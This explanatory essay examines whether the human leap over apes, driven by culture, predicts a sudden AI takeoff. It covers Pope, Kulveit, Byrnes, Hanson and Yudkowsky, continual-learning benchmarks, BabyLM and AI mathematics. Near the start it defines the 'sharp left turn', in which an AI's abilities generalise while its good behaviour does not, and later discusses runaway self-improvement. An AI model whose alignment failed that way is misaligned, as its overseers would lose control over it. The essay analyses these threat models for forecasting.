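A wild chimpanzee spends decades learning where fruit ripens, whom to avoid and how to crack a nut, and most of that knowledge disappears when it dies. Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that humans leapt ahead because culture let them keep a small part of what each generation learned. In his account, a small part was enough because brains learn so much faster than genes change.

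Pope was answering people who expect a "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's name for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while its good behaviour does not. They reason that evolution built human brains, which then gained abilities far faster than evolution had been adding them, so an AI might also gain abilities faster than its training adds them. Christiano had attributed the sudden human gains to what evolution was selecting for, while Pope attributes them to culture preserving learning that evolution had discarded.

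### Two updates a second

Evolution adjusts a species' genes slightly once a generation, while each animal's brain adjusts itself throughout life. Pope supposes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 631 million seconds, so one brain makes about 1.26 billion updates for each evolutionary step. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns, that leaves about 126,000 updates. Pope rounds this down and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

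The calculation assumes that one brain update is worth at least one step of evolution. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, because brains are probably better learners, but he doesn't test this. An evolutionary step reflects the births and deaths of a whole population and can shift many genes at once, whereas a brain update may record only a small fact, such as where somebody put down a stick. The table shows how many times faster culture would be than genes under other assumptions.

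| Share of learning that culture keeps | Brain update worth one evolutionary step | Worth a thousandth of a step | Worth a millionth of a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 | 126 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,260 | 1.3 | 0.001 |

Culture now changes faster than genes, since technology has changed far more than brains have in the last 10,000 years. But simple stone tools stayed much the same for over a million years while brains were growing, so for a long time genes may have changed faster than culture. Pope's figures therefore describe recent humans better than the ones who began the leap.

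Counting a billion updates also overstates the waste. Every young chimpanzee learns to climb, so the species loses nothing when an old one's climbing skill dies with it. Its knowledge of this year's figs would be little use to its grandchildren. Only learning that is both new and useful for generations is wasted, and nobody knows how much of that there is.

### Why AI training may have nothing similar to recover

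To discard learning the way evolution did, a developer would have to train a learner from scratch for billions of steps, make one small change to the design, and delete the learner. Pope points out that nobody trains AI this way, because it would be absurdly inefficient. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, which builds on its earlier updates until training ends. Researchers have tried nesting one learning process inside another, but on a far smaller scale. One such method used 10 to 40 times more computing in the inner process, and later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of it.

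Pope admits that developers train each new model from scratch, so they throw away the computing that went into its predecessors. He thinks this matters little because each leading model uses several times more computing than the last. If each uses ten times more, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest. Even if each uses only twice as much, perfectly reusing the earlier computing would at most double the total, which is far short of a factor of 100,000.

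He still sees two possible routes to a fast takeoff. AIs could contribute to AI research, and progress could speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. Or they could seek out new training data, for example by running and analysing biology experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many thousands of times faster than anything before it. He also expects the gains to be less general. He thinks humans became so versatile by continually adding to their shared stock of knowledge, which he compares to training data, rather than through a small change to the brain.

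This is close to Hanson's explanation of the leap, but the first route is close to what Yudkowsky feared. Pope's argument removes one reason to expect a fast takeoff, but only if he has identified what caused the human leap. He is confident that he has, writing that he doesn't think "there's anything else to explain here". Even if he is right, that doesn't make a fast takeoff unlikely.

### Other animals pass on learning too

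The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied to Pope's essay in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. He called Pope's version of evolutionary history something between "speculative" and "wrong", because death does not wipe out everything an animal has learned or done. Young animals imitate their parents, a mother's hormones can prepare her offspring for the conditions outside, and beavers inherit dams. If saving a little of each lifetime's learning were enough to set off a leap, more than one species should have built a civilisation.

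Kulveit supports this with mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action. They make up about 10% of the neurons in parts of the monkey's frontal and parietal cortex, and he infers that monkeys have plenty of capacity for copying. This is his weakest evidence, because monkeys imitate poorly despite having these neurons. Having neurons that respond to an action evidently doesn't mean being able to reproduce it.

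Pope replied that the channels other animals use are already full, so each generation gets the same head start as the last and the stock of knowledge never grows. A simple model shows how that could happen. Suppose each generation passes on half of what it knows, and the next adds one unit of its own. The total levels off at two units, compared with 10 if each generation passes on 90% and 100 if it passes on 99%. A species could pass on nearly everything it knows and still never accumulate much. Growth continues without limit only if nothing gets lost, or if knowing more lets each generation add more.

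So Pope can explain why other species have some culture but no civilisation only if he also says what allowed human knowledge to keep growing, which his arithmetic leaves out. In the comments on Kulveit's post, Jacob Cannell suggested that the decisive point came when people passed on more new knowledge than was lost through death, and that only symbolic language could have made this possible.

Kulveit thought this supported his view, because inventing language is a different kind of change from passing on more information of the same sort. He compared it to plugging modems into old telephone lines, which lets the same wires carry far more information. Language might similarly have let existing brains suddenly exchange much more. He also thought it plausible that wild apes would keep a sign language if someone taught them one. But Loulis's vocabulary was less than half the size of Washoe's,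 so such a language might shrink with each generation.

Kulveit lists language as only one possible cause of the leap, along with fire and easier ways of cooperating. He doubts that anyone can identify the cause by studying living people, since human genes have had some ten thousand generations to adapt to culture. Children's talent for absorbing knowledge might be a result of the leap rather than its cause. Similarly, the fact that chihuahuas are tamer than wolves doesn't show that dogs arose because their ancestors had a hidden reserve of tameness.

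To show why the cause matters for AI, Kulveit imagines a world in which repeating one particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that gives an ancestor a 50% advantage. Our ancestors could easily have passed on so short a string, but only after somebody stumbled on it, and progress would then have jumped. If culture began with a discovery like this, AIs might make a similar one. Kulveit doesn't say that culture began this way, and he is sceptical of drawing strong conclusions about sudden AI progress from human evolution. His objection is a good one against Pope's claim that nothing else needs explaining, but not knowing the cause is just as much of a problem for anyone who uses the leap to predict a foom.

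### A second acceleration

Pope describes a single bottleneck, which people had escaped long before anyone farmed. Yet growth sped up again when farming began, long after brains had stopped getting larger. One commenter on Kulveit's post proposed a late change in the brain's organisation, which is hard to rule out from fossils. But they also noted that farming began independently in six places. A change in the brain could explain this only if it arose several times, or if it arose before people spread around the world and then didn't lead to farming for tens of thousands of years. A steadier climate, denser populations and longer experience with plants are simpler explanations.

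Pope could answer that farming let more people live close together, so more of their learning survived, and that writing later had the same effect. This seems reasonable, but it means that culture released the wasted learning in stages. Pope guesses that people still lose 9,999 parts in 10,000 of what they learn. Much of that isn't worth keeping, but losing the rest is consistent with Yudkowsky's suggestion that humans have only just crossed their threshold.

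Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to inform AI safety, reviewed the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI development, and instead imagines a designer called Ev who creates human brains 100,000 years ago, leaves them alone, and comes back today. She finds birth control, video games and social media, none of which she had planned. Byrnes is confident that another 100,000 years would surprise her even more. The people in his story keep advancing with the same brain design, and they had no neglected learning from before their creation to draw on.

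Byrnes says this requires people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. He thinks Pope explains the sharing at length but leaves out selection and accumulation. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without having received any new data. In January 2025 Byrnes judged that no publicly available AI model did all of this to a significant degree. Models have since become much better at judging mathematical ideas, but he also had the more basic complaint that they could not permanently add an idea they had selected to what they knew.

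### Do AI systems lose what they learn?

A language model stores what it learns in training in its weights, or parameters, which normally stay fixed after the model is released. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is looking up notes in a separate database. Within a session, the model can learn a new notation or the layout of a program because it can refer back to everything in its context window, the text it can take in at once. That learning is lost when the session ends unless something has saved it. Kulveit proposed an easy test in which someone explains something new to GPT-4, then opens a new chat to see whether it retained the information.

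*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 essay, compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. These patients rely on diaries and notebooks. Similarly, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) rely on summaries of past conversations and on instruction files that they reload at the start of each session.

So Pope may be right about training but have missed a similar waste when models are used. Between releases, copies of a model work through a vast number of sessions, all starting from the same weights. This is somewhat like evolution, where each learner starts afresh and then dies. An important difference is that a developer can store the full transcript of a session and, where users permit it, train the next model on it, whereas a chimpanzee leaves no such record.

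*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) shows how much this difference matters. Agents running on six models played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight lives and remembered them all. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters, enough to state all the rules. All six models learned less in the chain. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from remembering its whole history was lost, and the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four lives.

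When each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives instead of a note, the loss vanished. Liu also kept the 300-character notes but let their writers consult the full record, which recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games with the largest losses. Most of the damage therefore came from summarising summaries. Some rules become clear only after several lives, and an agent that had seen one life and one note could not work them out. People may be better at learning this way. In an earlier experiment by Tessler and colleagues, chains of people who left messages about unfamiliar video games learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives, although each person had two lives and the games were different.

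Keeping the record is not enough if a model learns little from it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems improve with practice at six kinds of work, including forecasting disease outbreaks and exploring an unfamiliar database. Each system's score was the share of its possible improvement that it achieved. A system that earned 40 points out of 100 without memory and 55 with it would score 25%, because it gained 15 of a possible 60 points. The best system scored 25.4% simply by keeping its whole history in the context window. The same model scored 18.2% when it kept notes instead, and more elaborate memory systems also did poorly.

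These scores probably understate how well the systems learned, because even a perfect learner might not reach the maximum. Developers have also released stronger models since then. Even so, the systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, a series of essays from 2026, describes a similar shortfall in AI research. Agents together gained research experience much faster than any one person, but this had not made them as good at whole research projects as capable people become after years of practice.

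On this evidence, AI agents have almost the opposite problem from chimpanzees. A chimpanzee learns well from experience and then dies, while an agent can have a perfect record of its experience and learn little from it. Saving more transcripts would not by itself set off anything like the rise of culture, but a better way of learning from them might. The essay on amnesia calls this an overhang: models already have huge stores of knowledge and experience, so finding one missing technique could make them much more capable at once.

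Researchers are working on such techniques. The essay describes two designs from Google, Titans and Hope, in which parts of a model keep adjusting their own weights during use. In one test, models had to learn two little-used languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model lost much of the first language when it learned the second, but a version with Hope's slower-changing memory kept nearly all of it. These models were small by commercial standards, with at most about eight billion parameters. A separately changing model for each user would also be expensive, because developers save money by serving many people from the same weights.

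If a method like this worked on the largest models, the change would begin with a better learning procedure, as Yudkowsky would expect, but most of the gain would come from pooled experience, as Hanson would expect. How far ahead one project could get might depend on where its models stored what they learned. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that experience one model had stored outside its weights also helped other models. A rival that obtained this stored experience could use it immediately, whereas changes to a model's weights generally help little in a model with a different design.

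## What does it show that language models learn from humanity's written culture?

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from text that people wrote. Pretraining starts with a network whose parameters are random numbers. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Knowledge of chemistry improves the network's predictions of the next line in a chemistry textbook, so the adjustments tend to build that knowledge in without anyone programming it.

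Training on human writing is social learning on a scale no person could match. Textbooks, manuals and forum answers record what earlier people worked out, so a model can learn calculus without reinventing it. But these texts leave out much of what an apprentice picks up by watching and trying.

Brains and culture changed together in human evolution, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the human leap over chimpanzees. Language models are useful here because developers can train different networks on the same text, or the same network on different text.

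### Hanson's forecast

In his 2011 post *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson predicted that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", and that new general architectures would be "minor additions". One of his reasons came from the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko Yudkowsky admired for its architecture. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, since the more a system knows, the faster it can learn.

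Hanson's forecast has held up well in one respect. Language models can translate, summarise and write programs, although their designers built in almost no knowledge of languages or programming. Someone in 1950 with today's chips and code could not have trained a useful model, because there was almost no machine-readable text.

Lenat's next project, Cyc, is better evidence for the other side. It was a huge database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Hanson admitted that Cyc had a lot of content and still did not learn fast, and he wondered whether it needed more content or a different kind. In hindsight, it probably needed a learning procedure that could absorb ordinary writing.

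A poorly designed network learns much less from the same writing. *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints* (2025) compares several small networks that were trained on Shakespeare and then given the prompt "HAMLET:" to continue. The simplest design produced scrambled characters, a slightly more complex one began to produce strings that looked like words, and a transformer produced the most coherent text. These are toy systems, but the weaker ones resemble the apes raised among people, who had access to a culture but could absorb only a little of it.

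### How much did better designs contribute?

Until about 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, which take in text one token at a time and carry information from earlier text in a fixed-size memory. A transformer can refer directly to any earlier token in its context window. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small networks of both kinds. The recurrent network needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to 2023 training budgets, the researchers estimate that switching to an early form of transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of 352.

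The researchers estimate that better methods produced a total gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. They attribute a factor of roughly 352 to the transformer, 3.7 to a better balance between network size and amount of text, and 2.6 to everything else they counted. Because these gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, which puts the transformer's share at 72% of the total. The estimate is a long extrapolation, since their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. Recurrent networks might also have done better with more tuning.

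If the estimate is even roughly right, one design change mattered more than all the others together. That is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to what Hanson did, which was progress through thousands of small insights. But Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and the other leading developers soon adopted it, as Hanson would have predicted. Its advantage also grows with computing power, so a small team that had kept the idea secret could not have got far ahead without a great deal of hardware and text. A change in an ape's brain might similarly have brought little benefit until there was a lot to learn.

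After transformers became standard, most of the improvement in language models seems to have come from scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. It attributes 80–90% of the best models' performance to the amount of computing used in training, which grew nearly 5,000-fold. Improvements in method shared across the field were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computing. Methods mattered more for small models, and the computing that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell by a factor of 50.

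This finding supports scale over design, but it does not separate the effect of scale from that of culture. Mertens and colleagues calculate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with more compute therefore usually has both a larger network and more training text.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effect of the text from that of the model's design. They combined seven published model recipes with seven collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better text improved the models as much as using 12 times more computing would have, and better recipes as much as using 3.7 times more. But all seven recipes were transformers, so the experiment leaves out the largest change in design, the move to transformers.

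The later collections also contained limited new culture, since most were selected from the same archive of the web. Much of the improvement came from better filtering. Choosing what to learn from matters in human culture too, as in Henrich's model, where learners copy the most skilled person they can find. Patel and Han suspect that filtering helps large models less than the small ones they trained. They also think the newer designs may have been valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

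Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that, over the whole period, most progress in software may have come from better data, and much of the rest from a handful of design changes that bring gains at large scale.

### Are language models more like libraries than minds?

Some researchers think that language models' dependence on human writing makes them the wrong kind of thing to compare with an ape or a person. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that these models give people a new way to use information that other people have accumulated. They compare the models with writing, print and library catalogues, and also with markets, where a price sums up much scattered knowledge that buyers don't need to understand.

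They give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. In their view, that person is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers during training. They call the learning algorithms powerful but relatively simple, and "not really the key" to the models' success. They also argue that more data and computing will not turn the same designs into intelligent agents, because the models only sample and generate text and have no conception of truth.

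Shalizi (2025), one of the co-authors, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from one mind to another, as printing did. Culture always passes through something external, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and Farrell again call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

If they are right, language models play a role in the human leap similar to that of the printing press. The models would help people accumulate knowledge faster, perhaps much faster, but the new ideas would still have to come from people. There would be little reason to expect a foom, or runaway self-improvement, because adding knowledge to a language model, like adding books to a library, would not make it able to improve itself.

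This view explains well where the models' knowledge comes from, but the origin of an ability does not show whether the system that has it is an agent. An engineer also learned nearly everything she knows from teachers, textbooks and earlier engineers, and she is still an agent even if we describe hiring her as a relationship with all of those people. A system can both transmit culture and act on it, as every human teacher does.

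A second problem is that models do things no library can. Given a description of an unfamiliar notation, a model can start using it correctly, and AI agents can write a program, run it and correct the mistakes. Models trained partly by reinforcement learning have also proved theorems that nobody had written down. Farrell and colleagues could reply that they were criticising the idea that scaling alone would produce agents, and that developers did not rely on scaling alone. They also accept that artificial agents are possible in principle. But this defence limits their claim to a way of training models that developers have already moved beyond.

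Their remark about algorithms is also hard to accept as it stands. Every leading model now has a good learning algorithm, so differences in the algorithm explain little about which model is best, but that doesn't mean the algorithm was unimportant. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that recurrent networks would have needed hundreds of times more computing to learn as much from the same web pages.

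### How much language does a child need?

Language models need far more text than people do, which suggests that the human brain has some advantage of its own. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as much.

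Since 2023, researchers have run the annual BabyLM Challenge to see how much a model can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. The two main categories allow 10 million and 100 million words. One of the tests uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model scores a point if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence, so guessing would score 50%. The figures below come from *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026).

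| Learner | Words in the training text | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, which predicts the next word | 100 million | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, which fills in missing words | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT, which does both | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | – | about 90% |

ELC-BERT beat GPT-2 with a tenth of the text, which is some evidence that design matters. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the early competitions let developers train their models on the same text as many times as they liked. In 2025 the organisers limited this to ten passes for text-only models. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most effective entries that year changed the architecture or the training procedure. Many teams instead ordered the text from easy to hard, roughly as a child encounters language,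 but in earlier years this had not helped consistently.

Children still do better than any of these models. They reach an adult-like command of grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. The difference is greatest for constructions that are rare in everyday speech. To turn "the boy who is tall is happy" into a question, for example, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front, not the first. On tests of forming questions, versions of GPT-2 did barely better than chance, and training on 50 million words helped no more than training on 10 million.

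Wilcox et al. (2025) are more positive about the first competition. They conclude that models can learn robust generalisations about language from about as many words as a person learns from, though not yet in the way people do. Bazin and colleagues also think that children and models learn differently, partly because the kind of text models train on seems to make little difference. GPT-2 got the same grammar score after training on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as it did after training on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia.

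### Does the gap come from the design of the brain?

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 blog post, argues that most of the gap has other causes. A new network starts from nothing, whereas people bring a lot of knowledge to any new task. In one experiment, players could finish a simple video game in under two minutes, but took over 20 when the researchers disguised the objects in it. Children also learn words while seeing, hearing and touching the things they refer to. And a child's brain has perhaps 15 times as many connections as one of the largest models has parameters.

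The argument from the senses is the weakest of these. Steven Byrnes pointed out in the comments that people who are blind from birth, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as everyone else. Almost all the information reaching a sighted person's brain is visual, so if that information explained human learning, blindness from birth should reduce intelligence far more than it does.

Size probably explains some of the gap, but not most of it. In 2022 researchers at Google DeepMind fitted a formula for a language model's average prediction error:

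E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When developers split their computing optimally between N and D, the second term is about 0.82 times the third. An infinitely large network would remove the second term, so the third could be 1.82 times as large for the same error. The training text could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten.

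Many developers train on more text than this balance requires, because a smaller network is cheaper to run. Patel and Han say that leading models may use up to 100 times as much text per parameter. The formula implies that an infinitely large network could match such a model with about 1/140 of the text. That is a much bigger saving than Patel's, but it would only narrow a 50,000-fold gap to about 360-fold. The calculation assumes that the formula holds far outside the tested range, and that the brain would follow it.

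Evolution might have supplied the rest. The human genome has about three billion letters, so it cannot contain anything like the terabytes of parameters in a large model. But it could contain good settings for learning, which may not need much space. In an experiment the blog post describes, Lee and colleagues trained a network first on patterns a computer had generated on a grid, then on human text. The patterns contained no culture, but training on them first helped the network learn from the text up to 1.6 times faster. They were also better preparation than ten times as much ordinary web text.

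Inherited settings of this kind would count as design. But comparing people with machines does not show what changed after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees may learn about fruit trees and rivals just as efficiently as we would, in which case much of the brain's advantage over language models is older than the split. Language is probably different, because Kanzi heard people speak for years and still struggled with sentences that required him to group words. At least some of children's efficiency at learning grammar therefore seems to be specifically human, though the BabyLM results cannot show whether new wiring or extra neurons produced it.

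### Can AI repeat the feedback between learning and culture?

Some people in online discussions cite language models to argue that AI will not take off as humans did. Our early ancestors faced Henrich's startup problem, and their progress ran away only once better learning and a richer culture began to reinforce each other. AI developers have never faced that problem, because the written record already existed and they had every reason to build systems that could use it. That record will also stay about the same size until AIs add substantially to it.

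Gene-culture coevolution, combined with Christiano's point that developers aim for useful systems at every stage, gives a good reason not to expect AI to copy the human growth curve on its way to human ability. It is weaker evidence about takeoff, which begins at roughly human level. Around then, AIs could also start adding large amounts to the written record, ending the argument's assumption that the record is fixed. The resulting feedback could be faster than the feedback between human genes and culture, because developers can change a design in months, while genes take many generations to spread.

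Progress on a fixed record is not guaranteed to be steady before then either, because a network can get better at learning as it absorbs more text. Charpentier and colleagues found that 100 million words were too few for models to become reliable at learning from examples in a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. So part of a model's ability to learn comes from the text, much as some theorists think children learn how to imitate from their culture. A useful ability could therefore appear fairly suddenly even though the record had not grown.

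Others have drawn the opposite lesson about culture. Before developers began to rely on reinforcement learning, models had absorbed far more writing than any person could, but they fell well short of people at many kinds of work. On this view, the models should have done better if culture were the main source of human ability, so culture must explain less of the human leap than Henrich and Hanson believe.

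This is some evidence against the idea that knowledge is enough. But written text is only part of culture, and people also practise what they read about, with others to correct them. A medical student who had read every textbook but never examined a patient would be a poor doctor, even though medicine owes a lot to textbooks. The later gains from reinforcement learning also depend on text. Patel explains that this kind of training works only if a model already has some chance of finding the right answer, and pretraining on human writing gives it much of that chance.

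The table gives rough judgements of how strongly each observation supports design, scale or culture as a source of ability.

| Observation | Design | Scale | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with little built-in knowledge gained broad abilities from human writing | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Cyc contained a great many facts but did not learn fast | Moderate | Weak | Against, if knowledge is supposed to be enough |
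| Transformers needed much less computing than recurrent networks, especially at large scale | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| From 2022 to 2025, the best scores rose mainly with training compute | Weak | Strong | Moderate, because compute includes the amount of text |
| Better-chosen text helped small transformers more than newer recipes did | Weak | None | Moderate |
| Children learn grammar from about 50 million words | Strong | Weak | Weak |
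| Before heavy use of reinforcement learning, models had read more than any person but were less capable at much work | Moderate | Weak | Slightly against |

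## What do AI discoveries beyond human knowledge add?

AI systems have progressed beyond human knowledge, which we would not expect if they could only repeat what people had already worked out. The first famous example came from the board game Go in 2017, when language models could barely write a coherent paragraph.

### Three days of Go

People have studied Go for more than two thousand years, and future professionals spend their childhoods learning openings and tactics that earlier players discovered. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, used none of this knowledge. It began with random moves and played only against itself. Before each move, a neural network picked out promising continuations and the program looked ahead along them. The network then learned to favour the moves that this search had found to be best, so the next search started from better candidates.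 After three days and 4.9 million games, the program was stronger than any human and stronger than the earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side of the debate with Hanson. As he recalled the debate, Hanson had treated accumulated knowledge as the main barrier to sudden gains in AI, and had explained the human lead over chimpanzees as a one-time gain from culture. Yet AlphaGo Zero had discarded everything people had learned about Go and played better as a result. It was also simpler than its predecessors, and a single laboratory had built it without needing parts from across the industry. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than humans, without any AI redesigning itself.

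Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool among many. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists and fitting trends to data, and none of those tools took over the economy. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and Hanson thought the details of the combination mattered more than the design of any one part. He doubted that a single system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy, and he thought one more good tool was hardly evidence about that. He added that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

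The estimate of centuries now looks too long. A commenter on Hanson's reply proposed a reasonable test for the rest of the argument, whether AI systems would keep getting more capable without getting more complex. Language models have largely done so. A few years later, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, off-the-shelf design with a lot of computing power beat many specialised programs.

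AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence against the cultural explanation than Yudkowsky suggested. It played 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. The program therefore did accumulate knowledge, over the equivalent of about fifty human generations, but all within one network, so the knowledge never had to be taught to a new learner. Culture lets people learn more than they could discover in one lifetime. A program that can play 1,300 years' worth of games in three days has less need of it, at least in a game that a computer can simulate perfectly and with little computation.

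Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system, and replied that people had still needed centuries to learn it. He thought anyone who expected the difficulty of learning facts about the real world to slow AI down should write that down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

### Famous problems in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had also produced mathematical results that were not in the written record. One of the best-known concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether n yes-or-no switches can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps, so adding 50 switches multiplies the work by about a million billion. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, better methods could reduce the exponent only by a constant factor, such as from n to n/100. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this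 with a method whose exponent is a shrinking fraction of n as n grows.

An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input, producing 14 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The proof is also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An internal OpenAI model independently reached a similar result at about the same time.

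An attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed, illustrates how such searches can go. According to Anthropic, an employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When he asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of Claude working on parts of the task. It found a new lower bound related to the problem, but not a proof.

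### How can a model go past the text it learned from?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, so where most authors make the same mistake, the model learns to predict the mistake. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards the model for solving them. The model makes many attempts at each problem, a program such as Lean checks them, and training makes the choices that led to successful attempts more likely. Nobody needs to have written a solution beforehand, so the model can learn methods that no person has used.

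Reinforcement learning only works if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance, a thousand attempts will include at least one success about 63% of the time. But a network with random parameters, choosing among 100,000 possible tokens, would write one particular 100-token proof about once in 10^500 attempts. In mathematics, training on human writing gets the model to the point where some of its attempts succeed. In Go, two players who move at random still finish the game and one of them wins, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game without human examples.

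The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also relied on inherited mathematics in other ways. People had posed the problem, defined its terms and built the proof checker. The paper's 92 references include Stephen Cook's 1971 work on the difficulty of proving theorems, research published in 2026, and several items on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system from the 1840s. The list may not match what the model drew on during its search.

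These results are further evidence that language models are more than a cultural technology like the library catalogue. They don't show that a good enough mind doesn't need culture, because every AI that has produced research mathematics first learned mathematics from people.

### Where a program cannot check the answer

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they complain that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, where progress has been fastest.

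Some of their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and a budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as if it had been submitted to a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

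The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and those reviews raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, so lack of information was probably not the main problem. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to weak findings. Research students tend to learn when to abandon an approach by working beside experienced people, and little of that knowledge is written down.

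Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have overtaken. Still, the pattern fits how these systems learn. An automatic check can replace experienced judgement in training, and AI has gone furthest past human knowledge where such a check exists.

### Models that have read nothing recent

A cleaner test of whether a learner can go past its culture would be to train a model only on text from before some discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. For example, researchers could train a model on physics texts up to 1904 and see whether it arrives at special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. Researchers have started building such models, but mostly to study how well the models represent the past.

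*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several language models whose training text ends between 1875 and 1930. It measures how many bits each model needs to encode text from before and after its cutoff. The better a model predicts the text, the fewer bits it needs. The basic 1913 model needed 30% more bits for later text. Llama 3.1, a modern model with training text up to 2023, needed 42% more for text from after its own cutoff, so these figures don't show that models trained on old text are unusually bad at predicting later text.

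The dated models are also too weak for a failure to mean much. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, which has 774 million parameters and was trained on 26.5 billion tokens of books published between 1880 and 1914. Leading models train on at least hundreds of times more text. GPT-1914 imitates the style of the period well, but it can write nonsense, such as the advice in a passage on photography that the exposure "must not exceed one second at least". A much larger model trained on text up to 1930 scored 23 on the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), in the better of its two versions, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.

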